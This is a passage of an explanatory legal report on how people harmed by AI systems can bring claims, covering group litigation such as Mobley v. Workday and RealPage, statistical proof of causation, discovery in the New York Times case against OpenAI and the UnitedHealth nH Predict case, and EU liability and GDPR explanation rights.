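Publishing the results also carries the risk of being sued. In March 2025 Adalytics, an advertising research company, reported that software meant to keep adverts away from bots often failed. DoubleVerify, which sells such software, sued Adalytics, alleging that it was a competitor that had disparaged its product. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in April 2026, according to 43(B)log's *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the report was wrong.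 If it was, DoubleVerify deserves a remedy, but a small research company has to pay for its defence either way.

Germany has had a different problem, with lawyers who sent large numbers of warning letters over trivial breaches in order to collect fees. A reform in force since December 2020 made this less profitable:

- A competitor cannot recover the cost of a warning letter about missing legal notices online, or about a GDPR breach by a company with fewer than 250 employees.
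- In those cases, it cannot demand a contractual penalty with a first letter to a company with fewer than 100 employees.
- For minor breaches by companies of that size, a penalty cannot exceed €1,000.
- A claim is invalid if the sender acts abusively, for instance mainly to generate fees. The recipient can then recover its own legal costs.

These rules address the worry about fees quite well, but they may also discourage some useful letters. For example, failing to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot would probably count as a missing legal notice, so a rival that pointed it out would have to pay its own lawyer.

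The rules do much less against a wealthy company that wants to slow down a smaller one, because it doesn't need to recover its fees and a few thousand euros won't affect its decision. German judges can treat a claim as abusive if its main purpose is to hamper a competitor, but that purpose is hard to prove when the competitor has broken a rule. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs up to a statutory scale, which deters weak cases more than strong but petty ones.

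American defendants have less protection, because each side usually pays its own lawyers and a judge can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees under the Lanham Act only in exceptional cases. A defendant can bring an antitrust claim over a sham lawsuit, but must show that the suit was objectively baseless. A company with one plausible complaint can therefore keep a smaller rival in court for years without breaking any rule.

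## Can one case cover everyone an algorithm affects?

A business that sues a rival has to prove only its own loss, but job applicants rejected by software usually need to sue together. American judges let them do so only if their claims share a legal or factual question. Almost any two people share some question, but the US Supreme Court made the test much harder to meet in a 2011 case about Walmart, and lawyers on both sides of AI cases now argue from that ruling.

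### Why 1.5 million Walmart employees could not sue together

Betty Dukes, who worked at a Walmart in California, and several other women sued the company for paying women less than men and promoting them less often. They wanted to represent about 1.5 million women at some 3,400 shops. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs but only a third of the management posts. Walmart's written policy prohibited discrimination, but the company left pay and promotion largely to local managers. The women argued that this freedom had let a company-wide culture of bias influence thousands of separate decisions.

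In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, five of the nine justices found no common question in the women's claims. They held that a question is common only if answering it once settles something central to every claim. But Walmart's reason for passing a woman over could differ from shop to shop. One manager might have been biased, while another promoted by seniority and a third chose the best candidate. Justice Scalia wrote that the women needed some "glue" to hold the reasons for these decisions together. Their expert on workplace culture could not say whether stereotypes had affected 0.5% or 95% of the decisions.

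The four dissenters on this point thought that letting managers use their own judgment was itself the common practice. The majority rejected this view, though it fairly describes how bias can spread through a company without an order from the top.

The majority also said it would have been enough to show strong proof of a general policy of discrimination, or a biased test that the company gave to every applicant. A hiring algorithm looks a lot like such a test.

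### One decider instead of thousands

Legal scholars have developed this point into a more general theory. If Walmart had scored its candidates with a single program, experts could have tested that program for bias, and the result would have mattered to every woman it scored. The same can be true when separate companies hand a decision to one supplier. MultiPlan, an American company, helps set what health insurers pay doctors and hospitals, and an estimated 100,000 health plans covering more than 60 million people use its pricing tool. Medical providers who have sued over those prices can point to one system that replaced many negotiations.

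AI can also make a company's conduct less uniform. A brokerage that sent every customer the same brochure could face a single case over a misleading sentence in it. If it replaces the brochure with a chatbot, every customer has a different conversation. The chatbot's wording is partly random, so even two customers with the same savings and the same question may get different advice. A judge might have to read each conversation to find out who was misled.

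Differences in the chatbot's advice matter less if it replaces human advisers, who never gave identical advice either. Their importance also depends on what the customers have to prove. If the customers claim that the brokerage instructed its chatbot to favour the firm's own funds, that instruction is the same for everyone, even if the conversations differ.

Copyright cases show that the choice of claim can greatly affect how easily one case covers many people. Lawyers can search a list of files to find out whether a developer copied a book for training. It is harder to show that a chatbot's answers copy the book, because lawyers have to compare individual answers with it, and a user may have provoked the copying on purpose. The class in the Anthropic settlement was manageable largely because it depended on which books the company had downloaded, not on what Claude had written.

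### The defence that software only recommends

Even when everyone uses the same program, a defendant can argue that people still make the decisions. RealPage, whose software suggests rents for flats, and landlords used this defence when American renters sued them. The renters sued after ProPublica investigated the software in 2022. They alleged that landlords who should have competed had given RealPage confidential data and used its suggestions to push up rents together.

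The defendants replied that each landlord was free to reject a suggestion. If so, the case would involve thousands of separate decisions, like those of Walmart's managers. The renters answered that RealPage had pressed landlords to comply, and that landlords accepted 80 to 90% of its suggestions.

In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw, in Tennessee, let the main claims proceed. He relied most on the fact that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that competitors did the same. The landlords shared the data before RealPage made any recommendation, so a landlord who later ignored one had still taken part in the exchange. This reasoning answers the defence well, but it works best in competition law, where an agreement between rivals can itself be unlawful.

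In October 2025 Greystar, the largest American landlord, and 25 other companies agreed to pay renters more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, without admitting wrongdoing. The next month RealPage agreed to settle a separate Justice Department case. It accepted an outside monitor and limits on using competitors' confidential data, which must be at least a year old before RealPage can train its models on it. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. These settlements changed how the software works but did not establish how far it had determined anyone's rent.

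### Mobley v. Workday: from one applicant to a nationwide case

Derek Mobley's case against Workday raises the same issue in hiring. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed his complaint on 21 February 2023. One of his rejections came from Hewlett Packard, for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

People who allege discrimination in hiring normally sue the employer. Mobley had applied to many different companies that all used Workday, so he sued Workday instead. Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies but not software vendors. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint for lack of detail but allowed Mobley to amend it.

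On 12 July 2024, Judge Lin allowed part of Mobley's amended complaint against Workday to proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) starts from the statutes, which define an "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers hand it work they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet takes no part in that decision, but Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, helped decide which applicants to reject.

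At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical supplier that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. They accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the programming, so if the supplier were not liable, nobody would be. This reasoning is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because employers that buy screening software often can't see how it works.

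Judge Lin ruled against Mobley on two other points, finding that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, and that the complaint contained no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. That left the claim of disparate impact, which does not require intent. Workday objected that its screening varied from one employer to the next. Judge Lin thought that more than 100 rejections in many industries made it plausible that the screening had a common discriminatory component, but at that stage she had to take Mobley's account as true.

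The age claim then became a group case under a special opt-in procedure. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), dated 16 May, Judge Lin defined the group as people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. An applicant counts as not recommended if the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer saw that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

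This preliminary certification requires allegations that are little more than plausible, and its only effect is that people are notified of the case and can join it. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The judge replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

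Applicants could not easily tell whether the case covered them, because they did not know which employers had turned on the AI. In July 2025 Judge Lin added people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She also ordered that an outside administrator check each person's applications against a list of employers that used the AI features.

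More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Although that is a large number for one lawsuit, it is a tiny share of the people Workday feared would be invited to join.

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Judge Lin to certify a full class action as well. The request had been due in January, but they had asked for six more months, saying Workday was slow to hand over documents. They now allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In June the judge had kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

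Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and one asking the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both on 9 March 2027. The standards will be much stricter than in 2025. She will look at the evidence on the age claim instead of relying mainly on allegations, and a class seeking damages must show that its common questions outweigh the individual ones.

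### Are separately configured products one practice?

Workday argues that the applicants are attacking several products as if they were one. Bot Mutiny summarises its description of the three disputed features: Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two different companies built them and trained them on different data. Each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to set them up, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a judge would have to decide job by job whether an employer had really handed the decision to Workday.

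The applicants argue that Workday runs one recommendation system, so they all share the question of how it affects older people overall. Judge Lin accepted this provisionally in May 2025. If an employer switched the AI off, its applicants fall outside the group. Statistics can show the overall effect even if the AI did more damage at some employers than at others. She cited a case about promotions at the retailer Costco, in which company-wide practices justified looking at the whole country even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination. She also considered it irrelevant how closely recruiters followed the scores, because the alleged harm was having to compete on "unequal footing".

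Workday's point about customers' settings could affect whether Workday is liable at all, as well as the size of the group. The more an employer sets its own criteria, the more Workday resembles the maker of the spreadsheet, who would not be liable to anyone.

Proving their explanation of the bias would also make it harder for the applicants to argue that everyone faced the same test. They say that the AI learns from each employer's existing staff, which would explain how bias could get in unintentionally. Workday denies this. If it is true, the system would learn a different preference from an employer with a young workforce than from one with an older workforce.

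Judge Lin could divide the applicants by product, since federal rules allow subclasses. People scored by Candidate Skills Match have a good argument that they all took the same test, at least if employers could not change how it works. Fetch has a different function, so claims about it would need separate evidence. Subclasses seem to fit the facts better than treating three products as one or every vacancy as a separate case, though each subclass would need a suitable representative and its own expert analysis.

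Workday also argues from the applicants' written statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If the AI were harming people, one might expect worse results at the 112. But personal accounts are a poor way to detect a moderate bias, because most applications fail anyway. According to BIN 1340, a Workday witness testified that the company's recruiting platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. For the same reason, Mobley's own run of rejections would not prove his case, although it was enough to start one.

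The more damaging claim is that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Judge Lin expected that facts such as graduation year could often stand in for age. Without an analysis using such facts by March, the applicants' age claim could fail even if she agrees that Workday's AI is a single practice.

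### A thousand victims whom nobody can name

Even if a court certified the class, it would still have to decide who gets money. Suppose an algorithm rejects 6,000 of 10,000 older applicants, when a neutral process would have rejected 5,000. Good statistics can establish that there were 1,000 excess rejections, but not which of the 6,000 people would otherwise have gone through. For any one of them, the chance of having been wrongly rejected is one in six.

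Civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a chance above one half. If all 6,000 sued separately with only this evidence, every one would lose, even though the algorithm had certainly harmed 1,000 of them.

The problem is worst in fields where rejection is normal. If a neutral process rejects *N* people and the algorithm rejects *A*, the chance that any given rejection by the algorithm is an excess one is (*A* − *N*) / *A*. This exceeds one half only if the algorithm rejects more than twice as many people as the neutral process. In the example, even an algorithm that rejected all 10,000 would only bring the chance to exactly one half. If a neutral process would reject 90% of applicants, the chance can't rise above one in ten, however biased the algorithm is.

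The figure of 1,000 is also a minimum. If the algorithm accepted 500 people whom the neutral process would have rejected, it must have wrongly rejected 1,500 others to reach the same total, and the chance that any given rejected person was among them would be one in four.

An expert who runs all the applications through a fair program may not get a definitive list of victims, because two equally fair programs can reject the same number of people but different individuals. The method works better where there is a correct answer. If a diagnostic tool missed tumours that a competent tool would have found, an expert can identify each affected patient by running the old scans through the competent tool.

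A court can still order a company to fix an algorithm without knowing whom it harmed. Judge Lin observed in 2025 that applicants who want Workday to change its practice need not show that they would have got a job. She suggested that a trial could first decide liability and an injunction for the whole group, and leave damages to a later, individual phase. The one-in-six problem would arise in that later phase.

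The table compares three ways of awarding damages in the example, assuming each lost opportunity was worth $6,000, for a true total loss of $6 million.

| Rule | Who receives money | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each person must prove their own loss | Nobody | Nothing |
| The court presumes that each rejected person was a victim unless the company proves otherwise | Up to 6,000 people, $6,000 each | Up to $36 million |
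| The court works out the total loss and divides it | 6,000 people, $1,000 each | $6 million |

American employment law already contains a version of the presumption. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once claimants prove a pattern of intentional discrimination, the employer must show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting each person. Some courts have extended this rule to disparate impact. In the example, neither the company nor the applicants could identify which 1,000 of the 6,000 rejected people would otherwise have passed, so the company might have to compensate all 6,000, six times as many people as it harmed.

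Dividing the total makes the company pay for exactly the harm it caused, but real victims get a sixth of their loss and 5,000 people who lost nothing get the same sum. Judges have done this on a small scale. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that several firefighters who had competed for two promotions should share the value of those promotions. Judges have been much more reluctant in large cases. In *Dukes*, the Supreme Court rejected a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and apply the average result to the rest, which Justice Scalia called "Trial by Formula".

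The Supreme Court became somewhat more open to statistics in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on protective gear, but the company had kept no records of it. The justices let them rely on average times from a sample of video recordings, because each worker could have used the same averages in an individual case. The ruling does not help the 6,000 applicants much, because a one-in-six chance is poor evidence that a particular applicant lost an interview, whereas an average is reasonable evidence of how long a worker takes to dress. The applicants would need judges or legislators to accept that a group can have a loss even if none of its members can prove their own.

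### Two changes to the law, and what they would cost

Legislators can make group claims easier by shifting liability toward developers. A developer chooses the training data and tests the product once, so the facts about its conduct are the same for everyone affected, whereas each employer may use the product differently. Colorado's original AI Act took this approach and required developers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, although only the attorney general could enforce it. Judge Lin's ruling on agents has a similar effect under older law.

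The drawback is that a developer may be held liable for choices it did not make and could not see. If an employer rejects everyone below an absurdly high score, the developer might be liable for the results, and the employer would then have less reason to check them. The law can keep employers liable too, but claims against them bring back the individual questions. Developers might also protect themselves by leaving more settings to their customers, which would make their products look more like spreadsheets without making them fairer.

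The other change reduces the need to prove individual causation. A law can ban the use of a certain kind of tool on someone, whatever the result. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a job applicant said that an AI-scored video interview at the pharmacy chain amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans in hiring. On that theory, everyone who took the interview would have the same claim, including those who got the job. The Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans works in much the same way.

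A rule like this solves the one-in-six problem, but it can make damages disproportionate to the harm. If all 10,000 applicants in the example could claim $1,000 for having faced a biased algorithm, the company would owe $10 million, even if the algorithm had caused only 50 excess rejections and a true loss of $300,000. Few selection processes are perfectly neutral, so a company could owe large damages for software that was fairer than the managers it replaced. Federal courts may also refuse damages to people who suffered no concrete harm, as the Supreme Court did for most of the people with false terrorist alerts in the TransUnion case.

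Legislators could avoid the worst of this by allowing claims only above a minimum disparity and making the payment rise with the size of the disparity. Claimants would then have to measure the disparity, which they can rarely do without the company's data.

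## What evidence can claimants obtain, and when?

The job applicants suing Workday over age bias received data that contained no ages. Claimants need a right to receive documents, but they also need to know which records exist, who holds them and how soon the holder will delete them.

### Who holds the evidence

Suppose an insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing home because software predicted an earlier recovery. The patient has the insurer's letter and perhaps some medical notes, but a lawyer may need much more to prove that the software was at fault.

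| Evidence | What it can help to prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and output for one decision | What the system did to this person | The business that used the system; the person has a part |
| Logs of many decisions or conversations | A pattern across the group | The business, or the developer if it runs the system |
| Model version and settings | Which system made the decision | The developer; the business for its own settings |
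| Training data | Copying, or the source of a bias | The developer or its data suppliers |
| Test results | How often the system fails, and whether the company knew | The developer, sometimes the business |
| Internal messages | What staff knew and intended | Whichever company employed them |

Claimants can easily overlook the need for the model version that the insurer used. If the developer has since updated the software, an expert may be unable to reproduce the insurer's result. Logs can also be lost, because companies routinely delete them, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

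The evidence may also be split between companies. An employer has records of whom it hired, and its software supplier has records of how the software scored applicants, but claimants need both to show what difference the scores made.

### The United States: allegations first, evidence later

American discovery is broad once it begins. Each side can demand any relevant material that is not privileged (lawyers' confidential advice, for example), as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. Each side can also question the other's staff under oath before trial, in a deposition.

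But claimants usually can't get broad discovery until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make the claim plausible, and that a claimant who offers only conclusions is not entitled to discovery. This protects companies from searching millions of files because of a guess, but it also requires people harmed by an AI system to describe its faults before they can see how it works.

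*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Black video creators alleged that YouTube's moderation system restricted their videos because of race. The court rejected the claim because they could not show that YouTube had intended to discriminate. Any evidence of intent would have been in YouTube's own records.

Claimants get past this stage with indirect facts. SafeRent's opponents used national statistics on credit scores, and Derek Mobley used his own long run of rejections. A few laws also make companies publish something useful beforehand. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to tell applicants and to post an independent audit for racial and gender bias. In 2024, however, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. (An employer can decide for itself whether its tool falls under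 the law, so a missing audit does not prove a breach.)

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a New York court now handles its case together with cases brought by other publishers and authors. The publishers wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had used for training, and how often ChatGPT repeated them to users.

OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers and experts search its training data in a "sandbox", a closed computer environment in one room in San Francisco. In a later motion, the publishers say that OpenAI shut down some of their searches and that its engineers erased programs and results from one of the machines (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

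Answering the second question required conversation logs, which the publishers first requested in May 2024. They wanted 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. But in November 2025, OpenAI argued to the court that it should have to hand over only the conversations that a search for matching text had flagged as potentially relevant (OpenAI, 2025).

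Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the evidence disputes, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to fair use, OpenAI's defence that the law permits its copying. Those conversations are also needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copied articles, because matches alone can prove only that it did.

OpenAI also objected that the order would invade its users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards Wang relied on: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already limited what the lawyers could do with the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according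 to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing as a class, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

On 15 December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, about 20 months after the first request and shortly before the deadline for gathering facts. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

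OpenAI now relies on the sample of 20 million conversations that it resisted producing. In October 2026 it told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one reproduction per 830,000 conversations. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000, so the figure supports OpenAI's argument that copying is rare but doesn't show that the total number of copies is small.

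The publishers dispute the sample itself. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of conversations after they sued, including some after Wang ordered it to keep its logs. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat frequent copying as proved.

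The publishers also allege that OpenAI had tools for searching its logs while its engineer swore repeatedly that it would have to build them. They say they learned this only when the engineer gave a second deposition in April 2026, after the deadline for gathering facts. Wang had ordered the second deposition because he had come to the first badly prepared. These are one side's allegations, and she does not appear to have ruled on the motion. But discovery has a real weakness here, because a claimant who asks for data usually has to rely on the company's own description of what data it has and what it would cost to search.

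### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

In November 2023, patients and their families filed a proposed class action against the American health insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to refuse payment for care in nursing facilities. On 13 February 2025, 15 months later, Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to continue (date from Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

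The surviving claims were for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the main question was who had made those decisions, not how accurate the program was.

UnitedHealth then asked to split discovery into two stages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, after which the company could have asked for a ruling against those patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, citing the Supreme Court's Walmart decision, under which claimants need evidence about the whole group to show that its members share a common question.

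On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what UnitedHealth had to produce. The table summarises the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The program | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
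| Oversight | Papers and members of the company's AI Review Board; government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations into its use of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff | Performance and disciplinary records of those who recommend care; contact details of staff involved in ending payments to 300 patients | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Savings it expected on this kind of care | Its overall value, revenue and profits |

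Elkins included documents from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth started using nH Predict, so the patients could compare the company's practices before and after. She cited a Senate report that found the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it adopted naviHealth and the program.

She protected the source code because it had no bearing on a claim about a broken promise over who decides. That reason would not work in a case about whether the program made bad predictions. Claimants who bring the claim easiest to get past a motion to dismiss may therefore learn little about the fault that worries the public most. The patients will learn how the company meant its staff to use nH Predict, but they may not get the material needed to test its predictions.

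Discovery has continued slowly since. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about the price bids UnitedHealth sends to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, according to the patients' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026). Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to request class certification, and the case is expected to be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began.

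### Source code, and the secrecy that comes with it

When a judge allows access to source code, claimants rarely receive a copy. Their expert usually reads it on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked room at the office of the company's lawyers. The expert can search the code and take notes but can print only a limited number of pages. OpenAI's sandbox worked in much the same way for training data.

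Code review suits a system of written rules. If a program deducts 50 points from anyone with an eviction record, an expert can find the line that does it. In a machine-learning system, the code mostly describes how to train and run the model. The model's behaviour also depends on numerical values learned from data, so the expert needs the trained model and permission to run it.

A judge uses a protective order to limit who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. Some documents may be read only by the claimants' outside lawyers and experts, not by the claimants themselves. Recipients may normally use the material only for that lawsuit and must return or destroy it afterwards.

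Suppose a lawyer finds an internal test showing that a tenant score wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Under a typical protective order, the lawyer can't send that test to the housing department, a journalist, or another lawyer who is suing the same company in a different state. The department could use its own powers to demand the test from the company, but only if it suspected that the test existed. If the case settles, the test may never become public.

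A judge can still change the order or allow a particular document to go to a regulator. Florida has a law against court orders that conceal a public hazard, although applying it to a biased score would be a stretch. Documents most often become public because somebody relies on them in court, since Americans have a strong right to see the papers on which judges base decisions. In September 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported a newly public message in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Such a message matters because harm to the market for the original work counts against fair use.

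Even then, companies can ask to black out passages. The public version of the publishers' motion against OpenAI gives the date of the engineer's second deposition and quotes his earlier sworn statements at length, but black bars cover many of the answers that supposedly contradict them.

Protective orders have a strong justification. Without them, a company would have good reason to fight over every document, and judges would be much more reluctant to order it to hand over 20 million private conversations. Secrecy is harder to defend for an old test result that contains no personal data and little that a competitor could use.

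### What European courts can order

European courts generally order less disclosure than American ones. In many countries, a party has to identify the particular document it wants, which is difficult if only the company knows what documents exist. Article 18 of the European Union's Representative Actions Directive helps qualified entities, the approved organisations that sue for consumers.

The organisation must first present the evidence it could reasonably obtain, which must be enough to support the case. It must then point out that the defendant or somebody else holds further evidence. If it does both, the court must have the power to order disclosure, within national rules on confidentiality and proportionality. The defendant can ask for evidence from the organisation in the same way. Under Article 19, member states must provide effective penalties, which can include fines, for anyone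 who refuses to disclose evidence.

Being able to obtain evidence from third parties is valuable in AI cases. A consumer association suing a bank over its credit scores could ask the court to order the software company that built the model to disclose evidence, without having to sue that company too.

But Article 18 only allows judges to order disclosure, and a cautious judge may not do so. It also does not help affected individuals or business rivals, who still depend on ordinary national procedure. It is probably of little use in urgent cases. The Cologne court ruled on Meta's AI training 11 days after the consumer association applied, which left no time to order disclosure of Meta's engineering records and study them.

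### Injuries caused by defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, goes further for people injured by a defective product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but according to the new directive's preamble, a substantial software update can count as a new product.

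The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company installs it on a device or offers it online. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to private property, and for the loss of data they did not use for work. They can't use the directive to claim for discrimination, invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss, so it won't help a rejected job applicant.

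Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, which could keep a claimant from receiving large volumes of unexplained log files.

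The claimant still has to prove three things: a defect, damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions, which the company can rebut. A diabetic whose app recommended far too much insulin could use them as follows:

- If the developer fails to disclose its test results after a court order, the court presumes that the app was defective.
- The court presumes the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
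- Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The last presumption fits machine learning particularly well, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The claimant still has to produce evidence that the app probably recommended the wrong dose, but a screenshot and a hospital record might be enough.

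Groups can also benefit from these rules. The 1985 directive is first on the list of laws that qualified entities can enforce, and references to it are now read as references to its successor. A consumer association could therefore sue on behalf of everyone injured by the same app.

### What the EU gave up with the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for harms that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law for harm caused through an AI system. These could have included claims for discrimination and financial loss where national law allowed them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

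The part most useful for early detection was a right to obtain evidence before suing. Someone who plausibly suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could have asked the company for evidence and, if it refused, asked a court to order the company to preserve and disclose it. A rejected job applicant could have seen how a hiring tool worked before deciding whether to risk the cost of a lawsuit. Once a case had begun, the court would have presumed that a company that ignored such an order had breached its duty of care.

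The proposal also contained a presumption about causation. If a company's fault, such as training a model on unsuitable data, had probably influenced the model's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

The loss is limited, because the right to evidence would have covered only high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed the rules for those. Claimants would also have needed plausible evidence already, so the right would not have helped people who never suspected an algorithm. Companies and some governments argued that the EU should first see how the AI Act and the new product rules worked. But a person who suspects discrimination by software now depends on national procedure and on the right to see their own data.

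### Asking for an explanation before suing

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask any organisation for the data it holds about them. They don't need a lawyer or a suspicion of wrongdoing. The request is normally free, and the organisation must answer within a month, or three in complicated cases. If it makes significant decisions about them by purely automated means, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

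In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation a person can obtain of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her too poorly. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be.

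The credit agency had refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't decide for itself whether trade secrets justify withholding information. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see.

An explanation of this kind can expose a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name, but it won't show bias against a group unless people pool the explanations they receive. In 2018 a German project called OpenSCHUFA asked the public to donate the reports they had obtained from the credit agency Schufa, and journalists analysed more than 2,000 of them. Reports from volunteers are not a representative sample, but they can help identify what to investigate.

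Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these rights in court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Other drivers wanted to know how the companies allocated trips and set pay. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the account closures, but the judges were not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic. They ordered Uber to explain the closures and its automated allocation and pricing of trips. Ola had to explain, among other things, its fraud scores and earnings profiles.

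The drivers gained less from the judgment than Metcalf and colleagues suggest when they present it as a success that obliges the companies to reveal both data and logic. In October 2023 another Amsterdam judge found that Uber had still not properly explained why it had closed two drivers' accounts, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, which had built up at €4,000 a day. The drivers established an important right and eventually made it expensive to ignore, but three years after they started their cases in 2020, two of them still did not have an adequate explanation of why they had lost their work.

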